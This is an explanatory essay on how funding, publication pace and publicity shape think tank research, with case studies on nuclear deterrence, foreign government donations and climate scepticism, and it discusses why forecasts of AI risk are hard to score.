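# How Funding, Speed and Publicity Shape Think Tanks, and What This Means for Analysis of AI Risk

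## How think tanks are paid and how the quality of their work can be judged

A think tank is an organisation outside the universities whose main product is research and advice meant to influence policy. Think tanks write reports, testify to legislatures, lend staff to incoming governments and supply journalists with experts to quote. They work on taxes, schools, wars and climate, and some now publish AI risk analysis, meaning estimates or arguments about how likely and how severe harms from artificial intelligence are, and what to do about them. Critics have long suspected that think tanks' funding, and the deadlines and publicity that come with it, distort their analysis. That suspicion is hard to test, partly because of how think tanks are funded and partly because much of their work can't be marked right or wrong.

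The boundaries of what counts as a think tank are vague. *The On Think Tanks State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025) draws on a directory of more than 3,800 organisations, of which 67% are non-profits, 16% are institutes inside universities and 8% are government bodies. Most are small, with a median staff of 17. In *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, the sociologist Thomas Medvetz argues that this vagueness is essential to think tanks because they thrive in the gaps between universities, parties, government agencies and lobbying firms, and borrow something from each.

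A university researcher mostly answers to a discipline and publishes in its journals. A think tank publishes mainly on its own website and tends to cultivate a house position, so its reputation depends on what its staff conclude. A lobbying firm works for private clients and need not publish anything. Think tanks are hardest to distinguish from advocacy groups. An advocacy group starts with a cause and collects evidence for it, while a think tank claims to start with the evidence. However, Ulloa and her co-authors count advocating policy changes as something a think tank may do.

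Governments rely heavily on think tanks. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, a Northwestern University working paper, traced citations through about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. They called a document science-based if it cited at least one scientific publication, which is a lenient definition. Think tanks were the most common source of the science-based documents that government bodies cited, and accounted for close to 58% of Congress's citations to such documents. The other documents that government bodies cited came mostly from other government bodies. The comparison covers only policy documents, so it leaves out journal articles that officials cite directly. When Democrats controlled the House of Representatives, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher than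 under Republicans, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower.

### What think tanks sell, and to whom

Research is the obvious thing for a think tank to sell. RAND, a large American research organisation that began in 1948 with defence work, sells its research mostly by contract. According to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, RAND took in $555.7 million in the year to September 2025, including $426.2 million from contracts and grants. Federal agencies supplied 92% of the American part of that contract and grant money.

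Other think tanks sell access. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence policy institute in Washington, publishes a price list for corporate partners. A company paying $35,000 a year may request two private briefings with CNAS experts. At $65,000 it may request four and attend private roundtables, and at $125,000 or more it may request six and nominate an executive to the board of advisors. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) charges between $50,000 and $100,000 for its *Corporate Program*, which offers briefings tailored to a company's interests and promises to link executives with decision-makers in government. Both packages include events, and CNAS lists the chance to affiliate with a leading institute among the benefits.

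The main sources of income for think tanks are government contracts, foundation grants, company payments, foreign governments and gifts from individuals, and the mix varies enormously. The libertarian Cato Institute takes no government money. Its *Financial Results* show that individuals gave $48.1 million of its $74.3 million income in the year to March 2026, and companies gave $1.9 million. Foreign governments matter most as funders in foreign policy, where the Quincy Institute counted over $25 million from them to leading American think tanks in 2024, as reported in *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026).

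The form of a think tank's funding matters as much as its source. An organisation may spend core funding as it chooses, while project funding is tied to a named question, report or event. According to On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026), more than half of the organisations in its worldwide survey rely mostly or entirely on project grants and 18% mainly on core funding, while 40% hold less than three months of reserves. With reserves that low, an institute whose grant is about to end is in a poor position to turn down the next one.

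Core funding does not guarantee independence either. CNAS describes its corporate partnerships as general operating support, which is core funding, but the partners are companies with a stake in defence policy and a standing invitation to talk to its analysts. Some think tanks respond by limiting their dependence on any one donor. *The price of independence* (On Think Tanks, 2025) reports that Grupo FARO in Ecuador has capped each donor at 30% of its funding. It also reports an objection from Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear policy, who argues that a donor who profits from a think tank's findings has a conflict of interest however many other donors there are, and that a long list of donors can help to hide it.

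### Four incentives

The oldest worry about think tanks is who funds them, especially when a donor stands to gain or lose from the policy under study (stakeholder funding). Such a donor may interfere directly, analysts may censor themselves, or funding may determine which perspectives are heard at all. To show where this pressure acts, Gonzalez Hernando and Williams (2018), in *Examining the Link Between Funding and Intellectual Interventions*, divide a publication into its topic, its narrative (the account of causes and the recommendations), its format, and the position it gives the organisation among its rivals. Topics change easily. For example, most think tanks had no in-house experts on financial markets before the 2008 crisis brought attention and funds to the subject. They argue that narrative is the hardest to change, because an established institute that changes its favoured arguments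 to win a grant damages its reputation for independent judgement, on which its authority depends.

That is the best reason to think that funding from interested parties may do little harm to accuracy. But the argument is theoretical, and the paper illustrates it with cases without testing it. The survey evidence covers only the choice of topics. Of 116 think tanks whose income had fallen in the past year, 24% told Ulloa and colleagues that they had refocused to fit funders' priorities. Think tanks have little reason to admit this, so the true share may be higher.

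Publication tempo, meaning how fast and how often an organisation publishes and what sets that pace, can harm analysis or make it more useful. Think tanks in the English-speaking countries put out about 19 publications a year on average, compared with 4 in Central Asia. Resources for the Future (RFF), an environmental economics institute in Washington, reported 72 publications, 1,167 media hits and over 1.4 million page views in its *2025 Annual Report*. An institute that measures its year by such counts has a reason to split one careful study into several quick ones, and short project grants also leave less time for analysis. But a rough estimate that arrives a week before a legislature votes may do more good than an exact one a year later, and an analyst who publishes often has more chances to correct earlier mistakes.

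Donor alignment is the degree to which an organisation's views match those of its donors, whatever the cause. The danger is that nobody with influence over the work wants to find its errors. A reviewer who agrees with the conclusion may read a weak step in the argument charitably, and a donor who agrees with it may renew the grant. But agreement is not evidence of error. For example, a foundation that correctly believes lead paint harms children will fund researchers who believe the same.

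Think tanks also seek media visibility. Medvetz reports that their experts have to sell arguments to politicians, journalists and funders at once, and that one think tank president compared the job to that of a vaudeville performer who juggles and then runs into the audience to start the applause. He concludes that this often produces simplified and sometimes pseudo-scientific knowledge. A dramatic number gets more attention than a hedged one, which is a particular temptation for anyone writing about catastrophes. But publicity also exposes a report to criticism it would otherwise escape. It is unclear whether publicity increases influence. Ulloa and her co-authors found no correlation between a think tank's communications spending and its reported effect on policy, although both measures came from the think tanks themselves.

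### Selection or influence

Suppose a country has twenty institutes working on a proposed tax on sugary drinks, and a soft-drinks company gives grants to eight of them. A year later, all eight oppose the tax, compared with only two of the other twelve. This could be because the grants changed the institutes' positions, or because the company chose institutes that were already likely to oppose the tax.

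| | Opponents before the grants | Funded institutes already opposed | Funded institutes that switched | Funded opponents afterwards | Unfunded opponents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company chose those who agreed (selection) | 10 of 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 12 |
| The company changed minds (influence) | 4 of 20 | 2 | 6 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 12 |

A researcher who arrives after the grants cannot tell whether donors chose institutes that already agreed with them or whether the money changed what the institutes wrote. Telling these apart requires a dated record of what each institute wrote before the money came, and preferably a set of similar institutes that received none. Even that record can mislead, since an institute may shift its line in the hope of a grant, or change its views under a new director and attract a new donor as a result. In Gonzalez Hernando and Williams's account,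 the two processes reinforce each other because publications build a brand, the brand determines which donors the institute can attract, and their money shapes the next publications. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, which came to look moderate as louder rivals appeared to its right, lost appeal for conservative donors, and then shifted its position without any donor having to ask.

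Selection can also distort a debate without changing any analyst's opinion. If each of the twenty institutes publishes ten papers a year and a grant doubles that, the debate in the selection history begins with 100 papers on each side and ends with 180 against the tax and 100 in favour. Analysts who study think tanks call this perspective filtering, in which funders decide which questions and people get support. Each paper may be as accurate as before, but a minister who samples the literature gets a lopsided picture.

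In real disputes, we rarely know whether a think tank took its position before or after it received the money. The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank and a critic of the American attack on Iran in February 2026, suggested that money from foreign governments and arms makers might explain why so many institutes backed the war. But it also describes the Atlantic Council, which received the most contractor money in its count, as a long-standing supporter of such a war. That fits funders choosing an institute that already agreed with them at least as well as it fits money changing the institute's views. Several other institutes that argued for war disclose no donors, so the claim cannot be checked for them.

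### Ways to judge the work

Most people judge think tanks by reputation, which is a poor measure. Philippe Martin analysed how people in policy circles in developing countries rated think tanks, and found that the odds of a high rating were 2 to 11 times greater when the rater knew the think tank well. This may be because people in small policy communities protect one another. His sample was not random, but the finding gives no reason to think that raters were judging accuracy.

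Citations from other think tanks mostly stay within political camps, which limits their use as an easy substitute. Among the 51,704 citations that Kim and colleagues examined, left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited their own side more than twice as often as they cited the left. The sample has 72 left-leaning and 49 right-leaning institutes, so some imbalance would arise by chance, but head count alone would produce nothing near ten to one. The separation grew over the two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cited one another.

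Documents that cite science, especially highly cited science, showed less of this sorting. This was because they made more use of institutes without a clear ideology, such as RAND, not because left and right drew more on each other's work. The researchers could not say whether science reduces the division or whether less divisive topics attract more science. Citation counts also don't show whether a report got the science right.

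There are four better measures, each of a different aspect of quality. The most direct is to score forecasts. If an analyst gives a probability, a date and a clear test of whether the event happened, anyone can later compare the forecast with the outcome. One common method is the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. With enough forecasts, readers can also check whether the analyst is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability, for example, happen about 70% of the time. Few policy reports contain forecasts in this form.

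Comparing a report's claims with later evidence is a more widely applicable test. For example, an estimate of what a tax will raise can be compared with the receipts. The test is harder to apply when policy changes the outcome. If a report warns of a flood and the city builds a wall, dry streets do not show that the report was wrong.

Disclosure lets readers see a donor's interest, but it doesn't measure the quality of the work, since a think tank that names its donors can still make wrong forecasts and a secretive one may do careful work. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a disclosure rate of 35% in North America, 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. Disclosure also makes it possible to compare a think tank's work before and after a donor's funding, and so to tell whether the donor changed its views or chose it because it already held them.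 However, disclosure can be dangerous where a government is looking for an excuse to raid its critics.

Review before publication is the only one of these checks that can stop an error from reaching the reader. RAND puts all its research through a quality assurance process, while some other institutes rely on an editor and an in-house colleague. The value of a review depends on whether the reviewer knows enough to find faults and has a reason to look for them.

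### Why AI risk is hard to score

Scoring works best on frequent events with quick results, such as elections or monthly inflation. The gravest harms in AI risk analysis are rare, decades away or without any precedent from which to take a base rate, and a score that comes after a catastrophe may be of little use. If one analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%, a year without one is only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the first analyst expected such a year with probability 0.99 and the second with 0.90. After ten such years, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 2.6 (0.99¹⁰ / 0.90¹⁰). By then both analysts may have changed jobs, and the AI systems they wrote about will be long out of use.

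A think tank that misjudges next year's inflation finds out next year, as do its donors, but one that overstates or understates a remote danger may never learn of its error. The incentives of funding and publicity then have more influence on which estimate survives. Narrower claims are easier to check. For example, an experiment can measure within months whether an AI model gives a novice uplift, meaning better performance on a task than with other tools such as a search engine. Estimating the probability of an attack from that result still takes judgement about who would try and what other obstacles they would face.

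## Foreign policy think tanks, arms makers and governments

Claims about nuclear strategy, much like claims about AI risk, are hard to test. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nobody can rerun those decades without nuclear arsenals to see whether deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate) kept the peace or whether the world was lucky. The field's donors include arms companies that build the weapons and governments that rely on them, and both have a stake in the answer. This makes nuclear strategy a reasonable place to check whether funding from interested parties distorts analysis.

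Several scholars had complained that nuclear experts recycle a few old ideas, and that most leading think tanks met the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons with indifference or hostility. In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Egeland and Pelopidas, both at Sciences Po in Paris, investigated whether money had anything to do with it. They started from Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka's hypothesis that institutions which support the existing nuclear order get money, political backing and a reputation for relevance, while those that question it do not.

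### Who funds the top institutes

Their sample came from the University of Pennsylvania's 2017 ranking of the world's think tanks, a survey of quality, reputation and media impact. They took the top 40 institutes in foreign policy and the top 40 in defence. Many appeared on both lists, so this gave 53 institutes. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding, and Transparency International because it works mainly on corruption. That left 45, mostly in Europe and the United States, with a few in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

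They then read the donor lists and annual reports on each institute's website and looked for two kinds of interested donor: companies that develop, make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. Of the 45 institutes, 58% listed money from such companies, 91% from such governments and 56% from both. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that all 45 took money from at least one of the two, but their percentages give 93% (58 + 91 − 56), or 42 institutes. Nine of the 45 were part of a government or formally linked to one, which may account for the other three.

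The 91% is less striking than it looks because the list of governments is so broad. It has 39 states, including all 29 countries that belonged to NATO in 2019, as well as Japan, Australia and South Korea. A Dutch foreign ministry grant for a water policy project would count, and almost any Western foreign policy institute that works with its own government would qualify. Egeland and Pelopidas justify the broad list by citing interviewees who said that money from countries under an ally's nuclear protection can also discourage criticism of deterrence.

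The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large defence and foreign policy institute in Washington, reported receiving between $1.57 million and $3.56 million from 11 nuclear weapons companies in the 2018 financial year. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London reported between $732,000 and $1.08 million from ten. The Brookings Institution, one of the oldest think tanks in Washington, reported between $310,000 and $625,000 from four. Lockheed Martin alone funded 14 of the 45 institutes.

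These figures are ranges because most institutes publish only ranges. Egeland and Pelopidas could seldom work out what share of a budget the money made up, or whether it went to the people who write about nuclear weapons or to colleagues working on other subjects such as trade. They also left out funding from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, which they judged to be tiny by comparison. They expected the imbalance to grow after the MacArthur Foundation decided in 2021 to stop funding nuclear policy work.

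The survey shows that nearly all the top institutes take this funding, but it can't show what effect the funding has, partly because there is no unfunded group to compare them with. Egeland and Pelopidas also did not classify what the institutes published, so the survey has no measure of the institutes' views to compare with their sources of funding.

### Thirteen interviews

Egeland and Pelopidas looked for evidence of effects by interviewing 13 people in 2020 and 2021. Nine were current or former staff, fellows or directors of think tanks in the sample. The other four were grant managers, two from governments that rely on deterrence, one from a defence contractor and one from a foundation. Egeland and Pelopidas chose some interviewees at random and some deliberately, and found others by asking interviewees for names.

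The grant manager at the defence contractor said the company gave money to improve its brand, and in the hope that recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. For serious research, this manager would read peer-reviewed articles and books instead. A former grant manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state said that funding potential critics was a good option for a government that did not want a debate. People rarely admit such things unless they are true, but these statements are evidence only of what donors wanted. Evidence that recipients kept quiet has to come from the analysts.

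Egeland and Pelopidas sort the analysts' accounts into three mechanisms. The crudest is censorship. A former senior researcher at a top institute said that management had cancelled the researcher's entire project, and that the director had attributed this to pressure from its main funder. The researcher resigned. The same donor had earlier had a planned event cancelled, apparently for fear of what the speakers would raise. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that went bankrupt when its biggest donor, a government under an ally's nuclear protection, suddenly withdrew. The interviewee was certain that the donor withdrew because of the think tank's critical work on deterrence. Each account depends on one person's memory of what others said about a donor's motives. The interviewees agreed that such censorship is rare.

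Self-censorship is far more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and all nine thought it was a problem for the field. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one immediately answered "all the time". Another could discuss the role of capitalism in security only within strict limits, because the institute hoped to attract corporate donors. A list of the institute's current donors would not have shown this pressure.

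The third mechanism is perspective filtering, which Egeland and Pelopidas think matters most. A former grant manager at the foreign ministry of a country under nuclear protection described supporting cautious thinkers who favoured step-by-step arms control, to keep attention away from the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The ministry did not need to alter their reports because they already held the views it wanted. Egeland and Pelopidas also cite historical research on NATO in the 1980s, when administrators agreed to stall funding for studies of "nuclear winter", the catastrophic global cooling that a nuclear war might cause, and took it off the list of subjects worth sponsoring. Scientists were still debating whether this cooling would happen, and more research might have settled the question, so this is a stronger example than those from the interviews.

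As Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge, analysts who support deterrence may believe what they write, but they might not have the job if they held other views.

The interviewees disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One said that donors with contradictory interests forced analysts to water down their arguments into a banal consensus. Another said that a range of donors gave analysts more freedom and looked better to outsiders. A third, whose institute had close ties to one main funder, took some comfort in knowing that the funder could not easily pull out.

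These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. A think tank's independence seems to depend on whether its donors want the same thing and how easily they can leave. An institute with ten equal donors who all favour deterrence can survive offending any one of them, but a report attacking deterrence may offend all ten. A cap on each donor's share, such as Grupo FARO's 30%, helps protect an institute against the loss of one donor but does little if all its donors object to the same report.

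The 13 interviews can show that donor influence occurs, but not how often. If the researcher's account of the cancelled project is accurate, donors sometimes stop research at leading institutes. Seven of the nine analysts admitted to self-censorship, but even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 97%. The sample was not random, and the bias could go either way. People who left a think tank in anger may be keener to talk to researchers studying donor influence, and researchers who find interviewees through friends tend to hear similar stories, but analysts who still depend on donors have reason to play the problem down.

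Egeland and Pelopidas are careful in places, saying that their evidence makes the hypothesis plausible but does not prove it. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a short version for general readers, adds that they value and rely on the work of many of the institutes they studied, and that close relations with governments or companies can even help some research. Given these caveats, it is odd that the full article suggests treating think tanks that accept large donations from interested parties as public relations operations. The survey and interviews do not show that the institutes' published work is less accurate than anyone else's.

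The European Research Council paid for this study, and the research group behind it refuses money from anyone with a stake in nuclear weapons and from antinuclear activists. That removes one source of bias, although the researchers could have firm views without a donor.

### A paper for an ambassador

The best-documented case of a donor paying for a particular piece of research comes from the donor's hacked emails, which include the names, dates and sums that interviews with anonymous analysts leave out.

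In 2017, hackers sent news outlets emails from an account that Yousef al-Otaiba, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ambassador in Washington, used for official business. The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show Top UAE Diplomat Coordinating With Pro-Israel Neocon Think Tank* reported that the UAE had confirmed the hack. HuffPost authenticated at least one of the emails. The hackers chose what to release, so the record may be incomplete.

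The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show UAE Building Close Relationship With D.C. Think Tanks* (2017) reported on a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the defence institute that sells briefings to corporate partners. The study concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries that restricts exports of missiles and large military drones. The UAE wanted American armed drones, and the Obama administration had cited the agreement when it blocked some sales.

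In June 2016 Michèle Flournoy, the chief executive of CNAS and a former senior Pentagon official, sent Otaiba a proposal to analyse the costs and benefits of the UAE joining the agreement. "Please let us know whether this is what you had in mind," she wrote. In July she put the price at $250,000 and signed the invoice. Many people in Washington expected Flournoy to become secretary of defence if Hillary Clinton won the election, so the ambassador had reason to value the relationship whatever the study found.

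CNAS sent the finished study in February 2017, and Otaiba passed it to senior officials at home. In May he thanked CNAS and predicted that the report would "help push the debate in the right direction", adding that some drone manufacturers were pushing for a similar conclusion. In June CNAS published a separate paper arguing that American reluctance to export drones was harming American interests because buyers were turning to China. The paper cited the UAE as one example.

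CNAS spokesman Neal Urwitz confirmed to The Intercept that the institute had taken $250,000 for the private paper. He said that the money also supported an existing project on drone proliferation. He also said that the scholars had expressed their own views and that CNAS policy gave them full control over the content. According to Urwitz, CNAS had disclosed the UAE as a donor on its website and in congressional testimony, and had taken no UAE money before 2016.

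The emails show that the donor approved the question before the research began. They don't show Otaiba asking for a conclusion, or CNAS changing one to please him. The best test would be to compare the June 2017 paper with what the same scholars wrote about drone exports before June 2016. If they already thought that export limits were driving customers to China, the UAE funded scholars who agreed with it. If they had previously defended the limits, there would be much more reason to suspect that the money changed their view. Urwitz's claim that the project was already under way suggests that the scholars already agreed with the UAE, but it comes from the institute under suspicion and doesn't cover what the project had found.

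The arrangement was a problem even if every sentence in both papers was sincere, because a policymaker who read the public paper could not have known that its authors' institute had just completed a private study for a government the paper used as an example. The same emails mention a study trip for American think tank experts, for which the embassy expected to spend $150,000 on business class flights. An embassy official wrote that the purpose was to educate influential analysts about the UAE's policies. Urwitz called such trips fact-finding missions and said that dozens of countries organise them. That is probably true, but it does little to ease the concern about influence.

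### Norway's contracts and the think tanks' defence

The UAE was following an established practice. Lipton, Williams and Confessore (2014) had reported in the New York Times article *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks* that at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies and officials had given money to 28 major American research organisations since 2011. They put the total at $92 million or more over four years. Much of their evidence came from Norway, where a public records law let reporters read the contracts.

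In one of those contracts, Norway agreed to pay $5 million to the Center for Global Development, a Washington institute that studies aid and poverty. In return, the institute would press American officials to double spending on protecting forests abroad, to $500 million a year. This is hard to distinguish from lobbying. When the reporters showed the emails to the institute's chief operating officer, he said "Yikes" and promised to ask lawyers whether the institute should have registered as a foreign agent. The policy may well have been good, though. Many environmentalists supported it, and Norway's payment does not make protecting forests a mistake.

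The case of CSIS is closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its president, John Hamre, recalled that he had never heard of the "High North", Norwegian officials' name for the Arctic, until they invited him to a presentation about it. Norway soon began paying for an Arctic programme at CSIS. In March 2013 CSIS scholars urged the United States to increase its military presence in the Arctic to protect energy exploration and shipping, as Norway had been advocating. The money clearly brought the topic to the institute, which fits Gonzalez Hernando and Williams's view that topics change easily. It is much less clear whether the money also shaped the recommendation, since an American defence institute might have favoured a stronger military presence whoever was paying.

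The investigation also quoted Saleem Ali, a visiting fellow at the Brookings centre in Qatar, who said that an interviewer for the job had told him he could not criticise the Qatari government in his papers. Qatar had agreed in 2013 to give Brookings $14.8 million over four years. Ali said that readers of Brookings reports might not be getting a false story, but they were "not getting the full story". Such omissions are hard to detect with the usual checks on quality, because comparing a report with later evidence can reveal a false claim but not material the author knew to leave out.

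Brookings replied that the article contained "major omissions, distortions, and errors", according to KQED's *U.S. Think Tanks Influenced by Foreign Governments?* (2014). Its managing director said that if Brookings scholars helped Norway, they did so because their own research had led them to the same position. CSIS's spokesman said its agreements with foreign governments gave its scholars the final say, then acknowledged that some agreements had no such clause.

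The fullest defence came from James McGann, who ran the University of Pennsylvania programme behind the ranking that Egeland and Pelopidas later used. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014), he argued that a think tank would be foolish to risk its reputation, its most important asset, for one donor when it has thousands with competing interests. He added that institutes such as Brookings and CSIS have no official policy on the Middle East, and that their scholars often disagree in public. He also warned that Russia and other repressive governments were already citing the article to justify their own restrictions on foreign-funded groups.

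The reputation argument is the strongest of these, but it only works against misconduct that outsiders can see. A think tank that reversed its position after a large gift would look corrupt, and its reputation would suffer. One that quietly avoided criticising Qatar would lose nothing until somebody like Ali talked to a reporter. McGann's point about competing donors depends on whether the donors disagree. They often will on a trade agreement, but Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees said that all the funders had broadly the same view on nuclear deterrence. Disagreement among scholars is good evidence against a party line, but there may still be some opinions that nobody on the staff holds.

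McGann added that his programme had collected integrity policies from close to 40 leading think tanks, and that these showed well-established safeguards. But such policies, like the one CNAS had, show only that the safeguards exist on paper.

He did concede that the form of funding was a problem. Donors increasingly gave small grants for particular projects, and he wanted them to provide core funding so that institutes could do independent research. Core funding would have helped with the drone study, which Otaiba could order only because it was sold separately. It would help less when an analyst avoids a subject to keep donors to the whole institute happy. The experience of the interviewee who felt secure because the main funder could not easily leave suggests that long commitments may protect analysts at least as much as unrestricted funding.

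### Adding up the donations

The 2014 investigation was a single snapshot, but the Quincy Institute has since tried to keep a running count of donations in its Think Tank Funding Tracker. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* describes the method. Researchers recorded the donations that 50 prominent American think tanks listed in their annual reports and donor rolls. Where a think tank gave only a range, they used the lowest figure.

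| Source of money, 2019 to 2023 | Minimum total for the 50 think tanks | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | $110 million | Atlantic Council ($20.8 million), Brookings ($17.1 million), German Marshall Fund ($16.1 million) |
| Pentagon contractors | $34.7 million | Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), CNAS ($6.6 million), CSIS ($4.1 million) |
| US government | $1.49 billion | RAND ($1.4 billion) |

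Three institutes received about 60% of the disclosed contractor money. The true totals must be higher, because 18 of the 50 think tanks disclosed no donors. The table also leaves out the institutes' budgets, so it doesn't show how dependent each one is on contractors. A million dollars is a third of the income of an institute that raises $3 million a year, but only 1% for one that raises $100 million.

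RAND is the exception, because its own accounts show its dependence clearly. The US government gave it more than nine times as much as all the foreign governments and contractors in the table gave to the 50 think tanks combined. According to the Think Tank Funding Tracker, by March 2026 RAND had received more than $1.7 billion from the US government since 2019, while the next largest recipient, the Wilson Center, had received $52 million. RAND has a strict rule against taking project money or gifts from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department, but it still relies on those firms' biggest customer, the US government.

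This dependence gives the government great influence over what RAND studies, but it may do less harm to the answers than the same dependence on a donor like the UAE. An agency that commissions a study to decide what to buy has some reason to want the truth, because it will suffer if the study is wrong. A donor who wants a report for other people to read has no such reason. But agencies also commission research to defend decisions they have already made, and an analyst with years of experience in government and think tanks told Egeland and Pelopidas that funders mostly got research of this kind.

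Writers often use the tracker's figures to suggest that money explains what think tanks say. *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in Quincy's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft, notes that CSIS scholars praised Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan for a missile defence shield, while several companies eligible for Golden Dome contracts were each giving CSIS at least $250,000. *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and support for policies on Ukraine that would benefit the industry, but did not try to show that one caused the other. An earlier article on nuclear industry money in Responsible Statecraft (2021) included a similar caveat.

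Those admissions are right, because arms companies have good reason to seek out hawkish institutes. An institute's fame may also explain part of the pattern. Quincy found that American media articles on military involvement in Ukraine cited think tanks with defence industry funding seven times as often as those without it. Well-known institutes attract both journalists and corporate donors, so they would dominate the coverage even if the money had no effect on what they wrote.

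The Heritage Foundation may offer a better test of whether funding shapes a think tank's views. This conservative think tank has consistently called for modernising the American nuclear arsenal, and it used to take money from defence contractors. It told Quincy's researchers that it had decided to refuse such money to avoid even the appearance of influence. If Heritage argues for new weapons just as strongly for years without the money, that would suggest the contractors had been funding opinions it already held. If its support weakens, that would suggest the money had influenced its views, although new leadership or a new president could also explain the change.

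Quincy itself aims to expose the dangers of an "overly militarized American foreign policy", and it chose to track foreign governments and Pentagon contractors partly because it thinks they benefit from such a policy. The tracker omits foundations and private individuals, which Quincy puts down to limited resources. It therefore leaves out donors such as the Carnegie Corporation (2023), a foundation that gave Quincy a two-year grant for its work on Russia and its neighbours. Carnegie praised Quincy's commitment to restraint and diplomacy when it announced the grant, so it was choosing an institute for its outlook, which is the same process that Quincy criticises in others.

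Readers can still check the dollar figures against the published donor lists, but they should be more careful with Quincy's account of how the money affects think tanks. For example, its brief says Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed "dozens" of think tank staff and grant managers, when they interviewed 13.

### What disclosure would and would not reveal

By March 2026 the tracker had grown to 75 think tanks, 30 of which disclosed nothing about their donors, Responsible Statecraft reported. The American Enterprise Institute is one of them, although a moderator at one of its events once thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support. According to the Quincy Institute, think tanks that disclose no donors supplied 34% of the think tank witnesses who testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024. The House, unlike the Senate, asks witnesses to fill in a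 form about conflicts of interest, but many ignore it.

The survey rates that make North American think tanks look about half as open as Asian ones are less reliable than the tracker's own count. On Think Tanks published these rates in an article by one of the tracker's two creators. They come from a survey that Ulloa and colleagues sent to over 3,000 contacts. 333 think tanks answered, and Ulloa and colleagues describe the sample as not fully representative. Their report groups the United States and Canada with Britain, Australia and New Zealand, so it is unclear how many answers the North American figure is based on. Secretive institutes may also be less likely to answer surveys, in which case the true rates would be lower everywhere.

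Some American institutes have reasons other than embarrassment for keeping their donors secret. Donors ask for privacy, and Responsible Statecraft acknowledges that fear of political retribution is one motive for secrecy, at a time of new threats against left-leaning groups.

Quincy's researchers want Congress to pass the Think Tank Transparency Act, which would require think tanks to disclose their foreign government donors. The bill would have forced some of the institutes in the 2014 investigation to disclose more, but it doesn't cover donations from arms makers. Quincy also proposes requiring every non-profit that tries to influence policy to name any company or government, American or foreign, that gives it more than $10,000. That would reveal gifts from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but not those from foundations and individuals.

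Even the wider rule would not have revealed that the UAE embassy had commissioned a private paper from CNAS, what the paper had cost or who had approved the proposal. CNAS is among the more open institutes in the tracker, with four stars out of five, and it had listed the embassy as a donor, but the list did not include these details. Readers would have learned them only if CNAS had published the terms of the grant alongside its public paper on drones, which neither proposal requires.

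## Conservative think tanks and climate science

Think tanks' claims about the climate are easier to check than their Cold War claims about deterrence, because later evidence has settled some of them. From the 1990s onwards, conservative institutes in the United States published many arguments that the planet was not warming, that any warming was natural, or that it would do little harm. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of earlier research, reports that 130 of the 141 books promoting environmental scepticism published between 1972 and 2005 had links to conservative think tanks.

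Each year from 2015 to 2024 was hotter than any year on record before 2015. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded that humans had unequivocally caused warming. These institutes were wrong about the basic science. It is harder to establish whether their funding contributed to their error.

### What the funded groups wrote

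In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell compared the output of groups with and without corporate money. He collected 40,785 texts on climate change that 164 organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. The organisations all promoted doubt about climate change, and included trade associations and public relations firms as well as think tanks. Farrell looked for funding from the oil company ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations, the charitable arm of the oil and chemicals conglomerate Koch Industries. DeSmog, a website that tracks climate misinformation, reported that 84 of the 164 organisations had received money from at least one of them.

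The texts contain more than 39 million words, so Farrell used a topic model, a program that finds subjects without a list of what to look for. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to appear in the same documents. One set might be "carbon", "plants" and "growth". A researcher reads each set and names it, and the program estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Farrell's version also took account of the year and the funding, so he could see how funded and unfunded groups diverged over time. The slides for his talk *Climate Change Politics and Machine Learning* list 26 topics, from the melting Arctic to cap-and-trade bills, which would limit emissions and let companies trade permits.

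The funded groups stood out for writing more about the benefits of carbon dioxide and about climate change as a long natural cycle. According to Mother Jones' *Here’s a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding*, the carbon dioxide theme took off among funded groups around 2008, and unfunded groups never adopted it. Funding made little difference to how often groups attacked Al Gore, the former vice president and climate campaigner, or to what they wrote about cap and trade.

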